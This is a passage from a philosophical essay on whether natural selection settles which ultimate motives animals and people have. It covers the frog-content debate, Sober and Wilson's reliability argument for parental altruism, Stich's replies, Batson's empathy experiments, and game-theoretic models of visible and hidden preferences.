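Simpler animals make the no-fact claim more plausible. A leopard frog snaps at small dark things that move past at the right distance and speed. It cannot tell a fly from a pellet, so it snaps at pellets too. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies that the habit was beneficial. (Frogs also eat other prey, but philosophers usually leave that out.) When the frog's visual system triggers a snap, does it represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing?

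Teleological theories of content try to answer such questions by appealing to evolutionary function. In Artiga's summary, an internal state R represents a state of affairs S if there was selection for the mechanism behind R because it produced R when S was the case. But a fly, some food and a small dark moving thing were all present when snapping benefited the frog, so this condition doesn't by itself determine which of them the frog's internal state represents.

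Many defenders of these theories use Sober's distinction to decide what the frog represents. The habit of snapping at dark specks would not have evolved if the specks had been pellets instead of flies, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. Kim Sterelny therefore concluded that the frog represents a fly. Ruth Millikan takes the reasoning further and says that the frog represents food, because flies mattered only as food. Karen Neander bases her answer on what the frog's visual system responds to, and says that the frog represents a small dark moving thing.

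Fred Dretske argued that a state's content depends on what the state has the function of indicating. In his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation", he recognised that this leaves the content unsettled in a creature with only one way of detecting its target. He suggested that learning can settle it. If an animal can learn many signs of the same thing, its response to them is better described as tracking that thing than any one of the signs.

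Goode and Griffiths objected in 1995 that Millikan's kind of reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. Food mattered only because it raised fitness, so by this reasoning the frog should represent a fitness-enhancing thing, and so should every other creature, whatever it is looking at. Goode and Griffiths concluded that the indeterminacy is real but harmless, because different branches of biology need different descriptions. An ecologist can say that the frog detects flies, and a neuroanatomist can say that it detects moving dark spots.

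Artiga does not think this solves the problem, because if content depends on a biologist's purposes, the theory no longer explains how a frog's state can represent anything in its own right. He also denies that the descriptions belong to different levels, as "red" and "coloured" do. No ball could be red without being coloured, but a fly might not be nourishing and a dark moving thing might not be a fly. And he argues that defenders of teleological theories misapply Sober's distinction, so on his view they still have to explain what the frog's state represents.

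Watching the frog in new situations does not settle which motive was selected, because the theories disagree about what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. The beavers that ignore silenced leaks raise the same problem. We can say they want to end a noise, or that they want to stop leaks but fail to detect the silent ones.

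### Where this leaves the mothers

That kind of redescription does not work for the relief-seeking mother who has taken the drug. She stays on the bank knowing that her son may drown, so she is not mistaken about his safety. Even if no such drug ever exists, she and the caring mother have different ultimate desires, provided they would act differently if it did. The no-fact claim is therefore false of them, though it may be true of frogs.

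A function-based theory could miss this difference if it defined a desire's content only by the benefit that explains why the desire spread. Both mothers' motives spread because children survived, so both mothers would count as wanting the child to survive. Goode and Griffiths's objection then applies again, because every desire would count as a desire for fitness, which confuses a motive with the evolutionary reason for it. A more careful version of the theory could say that the relief-seeker's desire has the function of bringing about relief, which in ancestral conditions came from rescuing her child.

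The evidential claim holds only in a limited form. If two equally fit motives competed, we cannot infer from the history of selection alone which one prevailed. If only one of them was available, we may be able to infer it from that history, and researchers can also study living people and animals. Of the three claims, only the causal one holds in every case where two motives were equally fit.

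## Parental care as a test case: pleasure, concern for the child, or both

Sober and Wilson think that the mothers on the riverbank are not equally fit. In *Unto Others* they accept that selection acts on motives through their effects, but they argue that a parent who wants only relief would fail her child more often than a parent who cares about him. They conclude that natural selection is "unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives", though they call the case provisional. If their argument succeeds, it refutes, for one important behaviour, the premise that several motives produced the same behaviour with similar effects on fitness.

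In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Stich, who became the argument's main critic, nevertheless approves of the choice of parental care as a test case. Helping one's own children usually raises one's own fitness, so nobody has to settle first whether biological altruism can evolve. Sober and Wilson chose to argue against hedonism, the view that people's only ultimate desires are to get pleasure and avoid pain, because they consider it the version of egoism that is hardest to refute.

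### Predicting which mechanism evolves

Sober and Wilson introduce their method with a bacterium that has to avoid oxygen. Oxygen is more plentiful near the surface of its habitat. The bacterium could detect oxygen and swim away from it, or detect its depth and swim down when it got too high. To predict which mechanism will evolve, they ask whether each was available in the ancestral population, how reliably each would keep the bacterium out of oxygen, and how much energy each would take to build and run.

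Availability comes first, because selection cannot favour an oxygen detector that never arose. Reliability corresponds to the part of the fitness formula for W(m) that describes what the organism does in each situation, and energetic efficiency to the part that describes how much energy its mechanism uses.

If both detectors are available and use the same energy, selection favors the more reliable one. Sober and Wilson's Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle holds that detecting the thing that matters is more reliable than detecting something that usually accompanies it. The principle applies when oxygen and depth are imperfectly correlated and the oxygen detector is at least as accurate about oxygen as the depth detector is about depth. For example, if currents sometimes carry oxygen downwards, a bacterium with a perfect depth detector will sometimes rest in water with toxic levels of oxygen.

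The accuracy condition is essential. Suppose an oxygen detector is right 90 per cent of the time. A depth detector is right about depth 99 per cent of the time, and depth is a correct guide to oxygen 97 per cent of the time. The depth detector then leads to the right response in about 96 per cent of cases, so the indirect mechanism is better.

A bacterium might also have both detectors. According to the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle, it will respond more reliably than with either alone if each detector improves the response by itself, they fail at least partly independently, and they do not interfere with each other. Selection will favour the pair only if the added reliability is worth the added energy.

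### The child who falls through the ice

Suppose a parent sees her child fall through the ice on a lake. Whatever her motive, she comes to believe that he needs help. If she is an altruist in Sober and Wilson's sense, that belief combines with an ultimate desire for his welfare, and she acts. If she is a hedonist, the belief must first distress her, and she then acts to end the distress. A pluralist has both ultimate desires, so either one can lead her to help him.

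Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that altruism was less available than hedonism or that it uses more energy. A hedonistic parent and an altruistic one both have to understand that the child is in danger and want him safe, even if the hedonist wants this only as a means to feeling better herself. They argue that the altruist is more reliable, because the hedonist responds to her own distress, which is unlikely to follow every belief that her child is in trouble.

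To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that the belief produces enough distress in 95 per cent of emergencies, and that either motive, once active, leads to action 98 per cent of the time.

| Parent | Calculation | Share of emergencies in which she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0.98 | 98% |
| Hedonist | 0.95 × 0.98 | 93.1% |
| Pluralist, if the two routes fail independently | 1 − (0.02 × 0.069) | about 99.9% |

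In 1,000 such emergencies, the altruist would fail to act about 20 times, the hedonist about 69 times and the pluralist once or twice. If a second motive requires few extra resources, the method predicts pluralism, which is what Sober and Wilson conclude about human parents.

The pluralist's figure depends heavily on her two motives failing independently. But both start with the same belief and work through the same muscles. If the 2 per cent of failures happen because a parent freezes in panic, the panic blocks both motives at once, and the pluralist acts in 98 per cent of emergencies, the same as the altruist.

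A hedonist responds more reliably to a hot stove than a person who cares about something besides pleasure and pain, which reverses the result at the lake. When someone touches the stove, the burn causes pain, and the pain then makes her believe that the stove is injuring her, whereas at the lake the belief came first. She can act as soon as she feels the pain if she has an ultimate desire to end it, but she has to wait for the belief if she wants only to keep her fingers whole. Suppose pain produces the belief 95 per cent of the time and either motive produces action 98 per cent of the time. The hedonist then acts in 98 per cent of cases and the other person in 93.1 per cent.

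The principle therefore does not generally favour either caring about others or caring about one's own body. It favours whichever motive responds to the earlier step. In parents, this could be either motive. A baby's cry may distress a mother before she has any idea what is wrong, so a wish to end her own distress could be the more direct mechanism for answering cries, even if concern for the child is more direct when she sees the child fall through the ice.

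### Stich's objections

Stich examines four arguments that Sober and Wilson give for the altruist's greater reliability and finds none of them convincing. The philosopher Armin Schulz (2011) defended them in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, arguing that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion, that the others are too weak to establish everything he wants, and that Sober and Wilson's case remains compelling. The dispute depends largely on whether an objection removes the reason to expect altruism or shows only that hedonism was possible.

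Stich accepts that distress would sometimes fail to follow the belief, but points out that selection has often produced mechanisms with the same weakness. Fear, anger and disgust all depend on beliefs triggering feelings. People could have managed without fear if they had an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, yet they evolved fear. Sober and Wilson add that a hedonist's distress has to be strong enough to outweigh rival pleasures such as chocolate ice cream, which may take "tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear needs the same tuning, because the sight of a tiger has to frighten us far more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run. The philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out to him that altruists face this problem too, because an altruist has many ultimate desires and her concern for her child has to prevail over the rest.

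These examples show that a less direct mechanism can evolve, but not that directness has no advantage. A few exceptions do not refute an argument about what selection probably produced. It is also unclear whether fear is a hedonistic mechanism, since a frightened man may want to get away from the tiger and not merely to stop feeling afraid. The same is true of feelings for other people. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, argue that empathy can produce an ultimate desire to help, in which case any improvement in the helper's mood is a by-product and not her motive.

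However, that reply weakens the reliability argument in another way. If an altruist's concern depends on an emotion, the belief must produce a feeling in her before she acts, just as it must in the hedonist. With the numbers used above, she too would act in only 93.1 per cent of emergencies. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore favours only an altruist whose concern can move her to act even when she feels little emotion.

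Stich also describes a hedonist who can act without feeling distress at the time. She pulls her child from the water because she expects to feel terrible later if she does not. Sober and Wilson say that their argument would be the same for such a parent, but Stich points out that their worries about distress being absent or too weak do not apply to her. If she always expects the later pain, and the expectation moves her as reliably as concern moves the altruist, both parents act 98 per cent of the time.

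A defender can answer that something has to produce the expectation and sustain it. If a parent has ignored her children's troubles several times without feeling bad afterwards, she has grounds to stop expecting to feel bad. So over a lifetime she still depends on a link between her children's welfare and her own feelings, unless something keeps experience from changing the expectation.

Sober and Wilson compare the pluralist parent's two motives to the duplicate systems on a space shuttle. Stich objects that backups have disadvantages too. He points out that engineers leave some crucial systems without a backup, as the loss of the shuttle Columbia showed, and that natural selection has left people without a spare heart or liver. We cannot say that selection would favour having two motives without an estimate of the second motive's benefits and disadvantages.

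This is a fair demand, but hearts may be a poor guide to what an extra desire requires. A second heart would need its own muscle and blood vessels. A parent who feels distress about her child already has most of what a second motive needs, since she understands his situation and can work out how to help. Adding that motive might therefore require little extra, though it might also bring little benefit if the two motives tend to fail together.

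The argument Stich takes most seriously, and calls powerful and original, is about learning. Suppose a hedonist helps her child and finds that helping does not make her feel better. If she learns from experience, she may become less inclined to help, because a desire for a means tends to fade when the means stops working. Stich notes that she would first need some view about why helping had failed, and she might decide only that she had chosen the wrong way to help. But he agrees that both kinds of hedonist rely on a belief connecting help for the child with their own feelings, and that evidence or mistaken reasoning could remove it. Without that belief, their parental care would collapse, whereas the altruist's care does not depend on such a belief.

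Stich answers that the connecting state could be what he calls sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Cognitive scientists describe states of this kind. They take part in reasoning, but other beliefs can hardly change them. On Noam Chomsky's theory, for example, people speak by following grammatical rules that they cannot observe in themselves, and being quite wrong about those rules does not change how they speak. If a parent's mind contained a fixed state of this kind with the content "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", no experience would dislodge it. Her desire to help would then be as secure as the altruist's, even though it served her wish to avoid pain. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled this out, not that parents are built this way.

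One reply is that the fixed state could have evolved without being likely to. It had to arise and then spread, and Stich doesn't estimate how likely that was compared with the evolution of a plain desire for the child's welfare. He does note that selection often produces the same solution repeatedly, and that fixed states seem to have evolved for other purposes.

It is also unclear whether this parent is a hedonist. Sober and Wilson's definition of an instrumental desire requires a *belief* about means and ends. If the fixed state is not a belief, her desire for the child's welfare counts as ultimate rather than instrumental. Stich thinks it more natural to call the desire instrumental, because it still exists to serve another desire.

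The riverbank drug test does not distinguish a mother with the fixed state from an altruist. She wades in, as an altruist would, even if she has taken a drug that she knows will prevent all her future distress, because that knowledge cannot alter the state. To tell them apart, someone would have to remove her desire to avoid pain and see whether her desire to help disappeared too.

### When each motive should evolve

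Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, judged the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing and saw little prospect that evolutionary theory would advance the dispute. Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, also described an impasse, which arises because egoistic minds can also evolve to produce helping behaviour. Schulz proposed comparing how much thinking the different motives require. Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argues that differences in cognitive efficiency often create pressure on organisms to move away from purely egoistic motivation. Two motives could then lead to identical rescues and still differ in fitness because one requires more thinking.

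Piccinini and Schulz develop this approach for helping in general. Whether helping another animal is adaptive depends on how closely the two are related, whether the other will help in return, and whether the group rewards helpers or punishes those who refuse. No animal can work all this out each time, so selection favours shortcuts that are good enough. The simplest are reflexes and other automatic responses, which involve no desires. Piccinini and Schulz treat these responses as the default explanation of helping, because such responses evolved before desires did.

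Piccinini and Schulz expect different motives to evolve in different conditions among animals that have desires. An egoist decides whether to help by reasoning from its own interests. This reasoning is flexible but demanding, and it works best when the animal can easily foresee the benefit to itself, as in a direct exchange of favours. An innate desire to help should evolve where helping has been adaptive over many generations, the need is easy to recognise, and the right response varies too much for a reflex. Their main example is helping one's own needy offspring.

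Piccinini and Schulz expect animals to learn whom to help when the value of helping changes between generations but stays stable within a lifetime. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats live in groups whose membership can change and where some members take without giving. An animal that finds it rewarding to help reliable companions can come to want their welfare for its own sake. They call this "nonclassical" altruism because the animal desires another's good, although the learning mechanism behind that desire evolved because it benefits the learner.

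Their theory gives a clear prediction for parents, but it counts less against a mother who seeks relief from her own distress than against a calculating egoist. She does not have to estimate whether her son will repay her in old age. She sees him in the water, feels awful, and knows that getting him out will make her feel better. That takes little more thought than an altruistic mother needs. Any difference in efficiency between the two mothers would come from the machinery that connects beliefs to feelings, which parents may have for other reasons anyway.

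### Separating the motives in living people

Psychologists have tried to find out directly what people want when they help. Daniel Batson and his collaborators have done the most extensive work. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) sets out the empathy-altruism hypothesis, according to which feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. Empathy here means feeling *for* someone, as in sympathy or compassion, rather than sharing their feelings.

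The difficulty is that helping also benefits the helper. It can end an unpleasant feeling, spare her guilt or criticism, and earn her praise or a sense of having done right. Batson gave people another way to get such a benefit and observed whether they still helped.

*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (Batson et al., 1981) reports an early experiment in which 44 female students watched a young woman, Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. The students could take the remaining shocks in her place. If they chose not to, some could leave and others had to keep watching. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly completed, with answers either very like the student's own or very unlike them.

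Leaving does roughly what the drug does on the riverbank, since it offers relief without a rescue. If the students wanted only to end their own distress, more of them should have refused to help when they could easily leave. If they wanted Elaine's suffering to end, leaving would not have given them what they wanted. These were the shares who offered to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
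|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy mostly left when they could, as people seeking relief would, while students with more empathy mostly helped whether or not they could leave. Among the more empathic students, 91 per cent helped when leaving was easy and 82 per cent when it was hard. With 11 students in each group, that difference is one person, which is no reason to think an easy exit made them more generous.

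The result counts against the simplest hedonistic explanation. But a student might still have helped because she expected the thought of Elaine to trouble her after she left, or because she wanted to avoid feeling guilty. Batson and his collaborators then ran dozens of experiments designed to rule out such explanations one at a time.

Sober and Wilson reviewed this work in *Unto Others* and judged it inconclusive because they thought new egoistic explanations could account for the results. Batson objected that experiments had already ruled out the explanations they offered. He knew of no other plausible egoistic explanation, and said that Sober and Wilson should either supply one or correct their verdict. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. An inventive critic can always propose another hidden benefit, but Batson asks for one that is plausible and fits the existing evidence.

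Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, found Sober and Wilson's position confused. He argues that their reliability argument and Batson's experiments rely on the same everyday assumptions about how desires lead to action, so Sober and Wilson cannot defend one and reject the other. Batson asks what a relief-seeker does when she can get relief without helping, and Sober and Wilson ask what she does when she feels no distress to relieve. The arguments are closely parallel, but they depend on different further facts. Sober and Wilson have to show that such absences of distress mattered in ancestral conditions, while Batson has to show what his participants expected to feel.

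Even if Batson were completely right, the evolutionary question would remain partly open. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, grants for the sake of argument that the experiments show real altruism, but points out that all the participants were Americans and almost all were college students. When psychologists have compared cultures, people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies have often been unusual, so altruistic desires might be common in some cultures and rare or absent in others.

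Stich illustrates how this could happen with a teenager who runs every day because he hopes to make the Olympic team, then gives up the hope but still wants to run. His instrumental desire has become an ultimate one. The philosopher Chandra Sripada proposes that people also evolved a mechanism that gives them ultimate desires to follow whatever moral rules prevail around them, because a community benefits from coordination even when several sets of rules would work equally well. If the local rules required people to help others, they would acquire ultimate desires to help. Biological selection would then explain the mechanism, but local history and culture would help explain what people desire.

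Stich allows that parents may be an exception, because concern for one's own children could still be innate. Batson's early study cannot settle this, since Elaine was a stranger to the participants. People might help strangers out of learned concern and help their own children out of an inherited wish to relieve their own distress, or the reverse.

### How close the motives have to be

The altruist and the hedonist are equally fit only if distress follows the belief very reliably. With the numbers in the riverbank table, a hedonist whose distress follows the belief only 95 per cent of the time is about 0.1 per cent less fit than the altruist. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, that difference is about twenty times the level below which chance mainly decides between them. To bring the difference below that level, distress would have to follow the belief in more than about 99.7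 per cent of emergencies.

These figures are invented, and neither side has measured the real one. But they show that two motives can look the same to anyone watching a few rescues and still differ greatly in fitness. Sober and Wilson are therefore right that we cannot assume two motives are equally fit just because they usually lead to the same act. Their argument does not weaken the rest of the case for underdetermination, because reliability affects selection only through how many children survive.

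Stich's examples show why a hedonistic mother and an altruistic one could still be equally fit. "Hedonism" covers a mother who needs to feel distress now, one who fears remorse later, and one whose expectation of remorse no evidence can change. The first may well be less reliable than the altruist, but the third need not be. If the third mother's mind also takes no more resources to build and run, selection will favor neither her nor the altruist.

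## When other individuals can detect motives

Suppose a neighbour is thinking of stealing a herder's goat. Losing the goat would reduce the herder's fitness by 5 units. Chasing the thief would reduce it by another 8 and would not recover the goat, but it would hurt the thief enough to make him regret the theft. After a theft, a cool-headed herder stays home because a chase would only add to his losses, while a vengeful herder chases the thief anyway.

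If the neighbour cannot tell which kind of herder he is robbing, the cool-headed one loses 5 and the vengeful one loses 13. If he can tell, he robs only the cool-headed one. The vengeful herder then loses nothing and benefits from a motive he never acts on. This is a problem for the premise that a motive affects reproduction only through the behaviour it causes and the resources it uses.

Inspired by Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on cases like this in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Akdeniz and van Veelen revive the theory in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021). They explain its central idea, which is that acting against one's own interest lowers fitness, but being committed to acting that way can raise it, because other people take the commitment into account when deciding how to treat someone.

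Loyalty can benefit an individual in the same way. Suppose a trader needs an agent to carry goods to a distant market. If the agent is honest, each gains 5. If the agent runs off with the goods, he gains 8 and the trader loses 2. A loyal agent gives up 3 on every journey, but if traders can recognise loyalty, they hire only loyal agents, and a disloyal one earns nothing. The agent's commitment benefits him because traders choose their partners, whereas the herder can't choose his neighbour and benefits because his vengefulness changes what the neighbour does.

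Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that commitment can evolve among unrelated individuals who meet only once, and that it need not make anyone nicer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Someone known to reject low offers gets better ones, which leaves less for the proposer.

### What the fitness formula left out

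The formula for W(m) treated the frequency of each situation, p(s), as fixed. If others can see a motive, the frequencies depend on it, and the formula becomes

W(m) = Σ p_m(s) · w(s, b_m(s)) − c(m),

where p_m(s) is how often an organism with motive m finds itself in situation s. On the riverbank, what a mother would do in a situation with a frequency of zero made no difference to her fitness. What the vengeful herder would do after a theft makes a large difference, because it keeps the frequency of theft at zero.

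The neighbour might know about the herder's temper only because the herder chased the last thief. The original premise would then still hold, since revenge would be ordinary behaviour that has a disadvantage now and a benefit later. Frank's argument goes beyond reputation because it relies on signs of the emotion itself, such as a flushed face or a change in the voice.

A defender of the premise could reply that flushing is also something the organism does, and so counts as behaviour. That saves the premise but makes ties between motives harder to find, because two motives would then have to produce the same changes in face and voice as well as the same rescues or revenge.

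### Preferences that spread through their consequences

Economists have studied this kind of selection with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, each individual inherits preferences and acts on them. The choices of two players determine their material payoffs, which represent fitness, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. An individual can therefore want something other than fitness, and the model shows whether wanting it increases the individual's fitness.

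Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used the approach to explain why people might evolve to return harm for harm even when it is too late to prevent the damage. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, illustrates the approach with two people fishing in the same lake. If one fishes with effort x and the other with effort y, the first one's fitness is

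w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)·x − x².

The more the other person fishes, the less each unit of effort brings in. Two people who want to maximise their own fitness each settle on an effort of 4, where neither gains by changing alone, and each earns 16.

Now suppose a few spiteful people appear, who want to maximize their own fitness minus half of the other person's. If preferences are visible, an ordinary fisher who meets a spiteful one expects heavy fishing and cuts back to about 3.87, while the spiteful one fishes at about 4.52. If preferences are hidden, the ordinary fisher assumes he has met another ordinary fisher and stays at 4, and the spiteful fisher's best choice, given what she wants, is 4.5.

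| | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful fisher's effort | 4.52 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary fisher's effort against her | 3.87 | 4 |
| Spiteful fisher's fitness | 16.02 | 15.75 |
| Fitness of two ordinary fishers who meet | 16 | 16 |

The spiteful fisher puts in almost the same effort in both columns. Spite benefits the fisher only when the other person sees it and fishes less. Even then it does not spread to everyone, because two spiteful fishers overfish and earn only about 14.8 each. In a population with just these two types and visible preferences, spite stops spreading when about 13 per cent of people have it.

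Visible concern for others can also raise an individual's own fitness. If the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a hunt that needs two people. Two fitness-maximisers then have a fitness of about 44.44 each. A rare altruist who values her partner's fitness half as much as her own has a fitness of about 44.47 if her partner can see what she wants, because he works harder in response. If he can't see it, her fitness is 43.75.

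These gains are small, but the result is general. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's actual payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player through its effect on the opponent. As Alger explains, individuals with other preferences can therefore invade a population of pure fitness-maximisers when preferences are visible.

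In these models, however, a player reacts to another's preferences only because those preferences help predict what the other will do. An ordinary fisher would cut back just as much if the other person fished at the same high effort out of greed or stubborn habit. Even when he can see a motive, he has no reason to treat it differently from another that leads to the same choices.

### How often, and how clearly, others can see

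In "Evolution of Preferences" (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya varied the probability, between zero and one, that players observe each other's preferences, and asked which outcomes could last.

When players always observe each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, which here means that no other strategy would give both players more if both used it. When players never observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so that neither player could earn more by changing strategy alone. Every strict equilibrium, in which a player who changed strategy alone would earn less, is then stable, even if it is inefficient. For outcomes in which players do not randomise, these conclusions largely hold when observation is almost certain or almost absent, except that even a tiny chance of observation can make an inefficient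 strict equilibrium unstable.

A hunting game shows how this could happen. A person who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other person does. Two people who hunt stag together get 3 each, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose a few newcomers join a population of hare hunters, and they hunt stag with partners they recognise as their own kind and hare with everyone else. If two newcomers recognise each other in one meeting in 100, they average 1.02 when they meet. They get 1 with everyone else, so they never do worse than the hare hunters and sometimes do better.

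The result changes if each newcomer has a separate 1 in 100 chance of recognising the other. A newcomer who recognises her partner and goes after the stag will almost always hunt alone, because her partner has probably not recognised her. Newcomers would do better than the hare hunters only if each had more than a one in three chance of recognising the other.

The clarity of the signs also matters. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signs players see are almost uninformative about each other's preferences, however often they see them. So a facial expression that reveals very little at every meeting may have less effect than a rare outburst that makes the motive unmistakable.

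### Hidden preferences among similar people

When preferences are hidden and people meet at random, fitness-maximisers tend to win. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let similar types meet more often than chance would bring them together, as relatives do. They describe an individual whose utility from playing x against someone who plays y is

u(x, y) = (1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x).

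Here π(x, y) is the individual's own material payoff, and π(x, x) is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. The weight she gives to π(x, x) is k, a number between 0 and 1 that Alger and Weibull call her degree of morality. She is selfish if k = 0, and if k = 1 she chooses only by what would be best if everyone did the same, which Alger and Weibull connect with Kant's ethics.

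They found that evolution favours a k equal to an index of how strongly individuals tend to meet others of their own type. When a new type is very rare, the index is the chance that an individual of the new type meets another of that type, minus the chance that an individual of the existing type meets one of the new type. It is 0 if individuals meet at random and 1/2 for interactions between siblings, because a sibling of an individual with the new type has an even chance of inheriting it from the same parent.

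To see why, call the index r. A rare newcomer who plays y among residents who play x meets another newcomer with probability r and a resident otherwise, so she earns on average (1 − r)·π(y, x) + r·π(y, y). Residents with k = r maximise this same quantity, so they already play the strategy that would be best for a newcomer, and she can match their payoff but not exceed it.

Alger and Weibull work through a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Between siblings, individuals with k = 1/2 cooperate two-thirds of the time. A population of selfish siblings who always defected would earn 3 each. A rare type that always cooperated would average 3.5, because half of its encounters would be with its own kind, so it could invade. A population that always cooperated would earn 5 each, but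 a rare type that cooperated half the time would average about 5.13 and could also invade.

According to the first part of their theorem, individuals with k = r can resist every rare type that behaves differently if, whenever a strategy is a best reply to itself for them, they have no other best reply to it. The second part requires that for every strategy there could be a newcomer devoted to it. A type that settles on a single strategy can then be invaded if individuals with k = r would not settle on that strategy.

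Selection therefore rules out selfishness only where being selfish leads to different behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma above, individuals with k of 1/4 or less always defect, just as selfish ones do, so selfishness survives even among half-siblings, for whom the index is 1/4.

The theorem does not rule out other preferences that lead to the same behaviour as k = r. Alger and Weibull say that if enough types are possible, no type is stable against all the others, because some will act like the residents and earn the same. In the sibling game, someone with k = r cooperates two-thirds of the time. An altruist who adds half of her sibling's payoff to her own can settle on the same rate, and so can someone with a bare urge to cooperate that often. Selection does not distinguish between the three in this game, even though the first asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, the second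 cares about her sibling, and the third does neither.

Critics have questioned whether morality has any advantage over altruism even where the two lead to different behaviour. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, found a loophole in the definition of stability. If a game has no equilibrium of the kind the model allows, there are no payoffs to compare, and the moral type automatically counts as stable. They tried two ways of closing the loophole by letting players randomise. In one, altruists could invade whenever the two types behaved differently. In the other, every equilibrium among the moral type was also an equilibrium among altruists. Their earlier paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to the original theorem and a way to repair it.

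Akdeniz and colleagues also think that Alger and Weibull's definition of types that behave alike is too broad. A type has to match the residents' behaviour in only one equilibrium and only when it is vanishingly rare, and some types that meet this definition earn more than the residents once they are slightly more common. Two motives can therefore be equally fit at one frequency but not at another. But the difference in fitness comes from a difference in behaviour, so the criticism gives no reason to think that selection on hidden preferences can separate motives that always produce the same behaviour.

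### Faking the signs

If people reward signs of loyalty, agents can gain by showing the signs without being loyal. In the trading example, an agent who looks loyal and then runs off with the goods gets 8, while a loyal agent gets 5. Such impostors should spread until looking loyal is no longer evidence of loyalty, and real loyalty then loses its advantage. Models that assume visible preferences leave this problem out, as does Alger and Weibull's model, in which preferences are hidden and nobody chooses a partner.

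One of Frank's two replies was that some signs of emotion are hard to produce at will. Few people can blush on purpose, and an actor's smile often looks wrong around the eyes. This explains why faking is difficult today, but selection could still make fakers better at it. The reply is stronger if faking convincingly requires extra machinery. Unlike a loyal agent, who only has to let his loyalty show, an impostor has to display one feeling while acting on another. The extra effort and the risk of a slip lower his fitness.

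Frank also replied that loyalty can survive without impostors disappearing. Suppose a trader can pay 0.5 to find out for certain whether a loyal-looking agent is loyal. The check saves her a loss of 2 if the agent is an impostor, so it is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of loyal-looking agents are impostors. If impostors become more common than that, traders start checking and impostors lose work, but if they become rarer, traders stop checking and impostors prosper. The population can settle with about a quarter impostors and three in eight traders checking, where loyal agents and impostors both earn 5 on average.

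Loyalty and disloyalty both survive in this example. The two motives end up equally fit even though people can detect each of them and they lead to opposite behaviour.

Detection can also be too unreliable to help. In the goat example, suppose that neighbours who can't read the herder's temper always steal. A vengeful herder then does better than a cool-headed one only if more than 8 in 13 neighbours, about 62 per cent, can read his temper. Below that level, he loses more by taking revenge than he gains by deterring thieves.

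### What detection can and cannot separate

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some of the selection on hunter-gatherers acted directly on their motives as well as on their behaviour. They guess that early humans became able to read one another by using their own brains as models of other people's, for example to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. If they are right, the people best able to detect a motive were those who could have felt it themselves.

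Even weak detection could let selection favour one of two motives that lead to the same rescues and the same loss of fitness from rescuing. Suppose that people who notice a certain motive avoid its bearer, that this happens to 1 bearer in 50, and that being avoided lowers the bearer's fitness by 1 per cent. The average loss is the same as in the earlier example of the 1-in-50 emergency, so it is large enough for selection to act on in a population of the size used there.

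But others can detect a difference in motive only if the outward signs differ, and they may not. The mother who wants relief is visibly upset when her son falls in the river, and the mother who cares about him probably is too. Someone choosing a partner to raise children with could see that both are devoted parents without being able to tell what either ultimately wants. If he could tell, he would have a practical reason to prefer the caring mother only if the other might one day find relief without helping, perhaps by walking out of earshot. If such chances were common enough to matter to him, they would also have affected how many children survived, and selection could have acted on the difference even without partner choice.

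Some people care about motives for their own sake. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that we care about sincerity and about whether a friend *would* have helped us, even if we never needed it. Someone might drop a reliable friend after learning that he had helped only for the sake of his reputation. If enough people did this, selection would favour sincere concern over an equally helpful imitation. But anyone who drops a reliable friend also loses his help, so this preference for sincerity would need its own evolutionary explanation. The most likely explanation is that insincere friends have often turned out to be unreliable, in which case the preference still depends on a difference in behaviour.

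## What decides between equally fit motives in evolution

Suppose two motives lead to the same behaviour, use the same resources and look the same to everyone else. Selection then leaves their proportions unchanged, but a mother on the riverbank still has one motive, or the other, or both. Biologists have studied five factors that could explain which:

- Chance is luck in which individuals survive and breed, and in which mutations happen to arise.
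- The order of events matters when an early change alters which later changes are possible or useful. The usual name for this is path dependence.
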